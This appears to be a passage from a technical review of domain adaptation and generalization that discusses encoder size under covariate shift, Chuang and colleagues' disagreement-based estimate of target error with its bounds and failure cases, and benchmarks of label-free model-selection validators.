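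*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* had recommended the rule that uses held-out images. In its benchmark, plain training on the pooled domains averaged 67.0% accuracy over seven datasets and matched or beat eight specialised methods. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement about the rules to noisy tuning, since the benchmark tried only 20 settings per method.

They also propose that the specialised methods differ mainly in how much complexity they allow. To test this, they trained two-layer networks on frozen ResNet-18 features with eight methods and computed a norm-based measure of each network's complexity. Accuracy on the new domain tended to be highest at intermediate complexity, regardless of the method. Checkpoints from a single run of plain training showed a similar pattern, so part of the effect may reflect training time.

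### Model size under shift

The last column of the table compares encoders of different sizes with the same pretraining method. The larger transformer has about four times as many weights as the smaller one. It did better on four of the five datasets and equally well on the other, leading by 2.7 points on average. The best combination was therefore a large encoder with a tightly limited predictor, which is almost the opposite of the advice to limit the encoder.

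There is theory on this side too. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington study a network whose hidden layer has fixed random weights, so that training fits only the output layer. They show that models with more parameters than training examples are more robust to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not.

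One way size can help is by reducing the noise that the random hidden weights add to the predictions. The variance of this noise is roughly inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. Suppose that with 100 hidden units the noise adds 0.10 to the source error, and that the shift triples this contribution. The shift then raises the error by 0.20. With 1,000 units, the noise adds 0.01 to the source error, and the same tripling raises the error by 0.02.

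These results fit with the U-shaped depth curves because the encoders were trained differently. In the random-feature model and the frozen transformers, nothing trains the encoder to match the two domains, so extra capacity can't be used to swap classes. Chuang and colleagues trained their digit encoders from scratch to match the domains, and even there extra width did little damage. Bubeck and Sellke's result that smooth fitting takes many parameters also suggests that parameter count is the wrong thing to limit.

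This reconciliation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies varied size and alignment together. Size also isn't the only factor. In the November 2026 study by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, transformers of equal size gained different amounts from a better choice of layer, depending on their pretraining.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization*, argue that plain training on pooled domains has been hard to beat mainly on datasets with covariate shift. They argue for giving the model information about the domain when the relation between input and label changes across domains. A finding that a large, plainly trained model is enough may therefore not hold for such data.

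### Estimating target error from disagreement

Choosing the strength of a limit requires an estimate of target error, and the rule from Li and colleagues can't be used with one source domain and no target labels. In 2020, Chuang and colleagues proposed estimating target error as the most that a second adapted model can disagree with the model under test while still satisfying the training objective.

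Let $h$ be the model under test and let $P$ be a set of other models, which they call check models. For every $h$,

$$R_T(h) \le \sup_{h'\in P} R_T(h,h') + \inf_{h'\in P} R_T(h').$$

The first term is the largest disagreement with any check model on target inputs, and it needs no labels. The second is the target risk of the best check model, which is unknown. To prove the bound, go from $h$ to the best check model and from there to the true labels, using the triangle inequality. A second inequality limits how far the estimate can be wrong in either direction:

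$$\Big|\sup_{h'\in P} R_T(h,h') - R_T(h)\Big| \le \sup_{h'\in P} R_T(h').$$

The estimate is therefore good if every check model is good. Chuang and colleagues take $P$ to be all domain-invariant models whose training objective, source risk plus weighted latent divergence, is at most some small $\epsilon$. The computation has four steps:

1. Train a check model $f'g'$ in the ordinary way, on source labels and domain alignment.
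2. Keep $h$ fixed and train the check model further to maximise
$$R_T(h, f'g') - \lambda\big[R_S(f'g') + \alpha\, d(p_S^{g'}, p_T^{g'})\big].$$
3. Check on held-out data that the check model's own objective is still at most $\epsilon$.
4. Read the disagreement between the two models on target inputs as the estimated target error of $h$.

With $\lambda = 50$, the value used in the digit and Office-31 experiments, the check model's disagreement must rise by 0.5 to offset a rise of 0.01 in its own objective. The check model can therefore change its predictions only on target images whose predictions the objective barely constrains.

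Suppose there are two classes and ten target images, and $h$ mislabels two of them. A check model that mislabels one other image disagrees with $h$ on three, so the estimate is 0.3 while the true error is 0.2. If the encoder class is so rich that swapping the two classes completely also satisfies the objective, the check model can disagree on all eight images that $h$ gets right, and the estimate can rise to 0.8. A good estimate therefore requires a suitable limit on the check model's encoder, but the estimate is meant to help choose such a limit.

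The error estimate can fail in two of the earlier examples. In Johansson and colleagues' square, the encoder that keeps $x_1$ and the one that keeps $x_2$ both satisfy the objective perfectly but disagree on every target input. The estimated error is 1 for both, which is right for one and wrong for the other, though a practitioner can at least see from it that the data don't determine the answer. The failure is worse in Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example. Agreement among adapted models is evidence of accuracy only if at least one of them is accurate. If the encoder may have only one bend and the target labels are reversed, every check model makes the same mistakes as $h$, so the estimate is 0 while the true error is 1.

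### Accuracy of the estimate and its use for choosing depth

Chuang and colleagues tested the estimate on twelve pairs of digit domains and six pairs of Office-31 domains. They compared it with source risk plus an estimated Ben-David divergence, and with source risk plus the drop in the model's average confidence from source to target images. Each cell gives the estimate's average absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then its correlation with the true target error.

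| Models under test | Disagreement | Ben-David estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| source-only, digits | 0.073; 0.880 | 0.450; 0.585 | 0.406; 0.103 |
| source-only, objects | 0.034; 0.995 | 0.281; 0.945 | 0.106; 0.551 |
| DANN, digits | 0.043; 0.957 | 0.124; 0.693 | 0.242; 0.273 |
| DANN, objects | 0.021; 0.986 | 0.114; 0.932 | 0.088; 0.459 |

The disagreement estimate was clearly the best in all four rows. Confidence mostly underestimated the error, because networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers on shifted data. When Chuang and colleagues gave the check models deeper encoders, with six layers instead of four on digits and twelve instead of six on objects, the estimates were slightly too high, as the theory predicts.

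The check model also identifies individual mistakes, with each disagreement between it and $h$ on an image counted as a predicted error by $h$. On four transfers, these predictions had F1 scores between 0.885 and 0.985. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of predicted errors that were real.

To choose the layer at which to align the domains, Chuang and colleagues estimate the worst error that a well-trained model with that division could have. For each division $i$ they train two models together, $h$ with that division and a check model $h'$ from a reference set $P$, and look for

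$$\sup_{h\in P_i,\; h'\in P} R_T(h,h'),$$

where $P_i$ contains the models with division $i$ that reach a low objective. They then pick the division with the smallest value. In their plots, these estimates identified the best division, and the choice of reference models made little difference. They also used the disagreement to decide when to stop training, and on MNIST to MNIST-M it almost coincided with the true target error throughout the run.

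In principle the same procedure could set a Lipschitz cap or a weight-norm penalty, with $P_i$ containing the models under the $i$-th candidate value, but Chuang and colleagues tested it only on layer division and stopping time. The reference set of check models should be the same for all candidates. If each candidate had its own, a very tight limit that allowed only one wrong alignment would show no disagreement and look ideal.

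On digits, the estimate for DANN was off by 4.3 points on average. This error is small compared with the 19.5-point gap between the best and worst layer divisions on MNIST to MNIST-M, but larger than the average gain of 3.4 points that Shu and colleagues got from virtual adversarial training. Errors that affect all candidates equally would not change their order, so the ranking within one pair of domains may be more reliable than this comparison suggests.

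### Large tests of label-free selection

Researchers have proposed many other scores, called validators, for choosing among adapted models without target labels. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) tested validators in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check*. They first tuned many adaptation algorithms with target labels and found smaller differences between algorithms than the literature had suggested. When they replaced the labels with validators, the validators correlated poorly with true accuracy, and the resulting loss of accuracy was much larger than the differences between algorithms.

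Their 2022 follow-up, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared eight validators on a million saved models. Two of the three new validators ranked best in various settings, but a simple baseline was best in many cases. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) tested another set of validation scores and found that realistically achievable performance is often worse than published results suggest. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) extended such tests to older, shallow adaptation methods and to text, biomedical and tabular data.

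Choosing the layer with the highest source accuracy is the obvious baseline, and it would have worked well in one of the main experiments on depth. In Shu and colleagues' table of eight alignment layers, ranking DANN's layers by source accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by target accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.95). The rule would have picked a layer with 57.9% target accuracy, against 60.3% for the best layer. For VADA it picks the best layer. However, source accuracy differs by only a few tenths of a point among the top layers, and each figure comes from a single run. The rule may also fail where source error changes little with depth, which was the case for Chuang and colleagues' MNIST encoders.

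Entropy on target images was the best single predictor in the study by Vedantam and colleagues, but it is a poor way to choose the strength of a method that minimises entropy. A stronger penalty lowers entropy whether or not the predictions become more accurate.

Given these results, a practitioner who has to guess the strength of a penalty on the encoder, or choose it with a validator, should expect smaller gains than Shu and colleagues and Mao and colleagues report, and perhaps worse performance than an untuned baseline, because both groups tuned their penalties on labelled target images. The problem is milder for depth, because Chuang and colleagues plotted every depth, but finding the minimum of their curves still takes target labels or an estimate like theirs.

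Tuning also produces chance gains when researchers report the best run from a search. Suppose that seven settings are equally good and that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the value Mao and colleagues measured on MNIST to SVHN. The best of seven runs will beat the average by about 1.1 points, and the best of 20 by about 1.5. These chance gains are small next to the 9.3 points by which Mao and colleagues' mixup penalty beat virtual adversarial training on that task. But they are about as large as many of the one- or two-point gains reported for smoothness and norm penalties, and they inflate the comparison most when the baseline has had less tuning.
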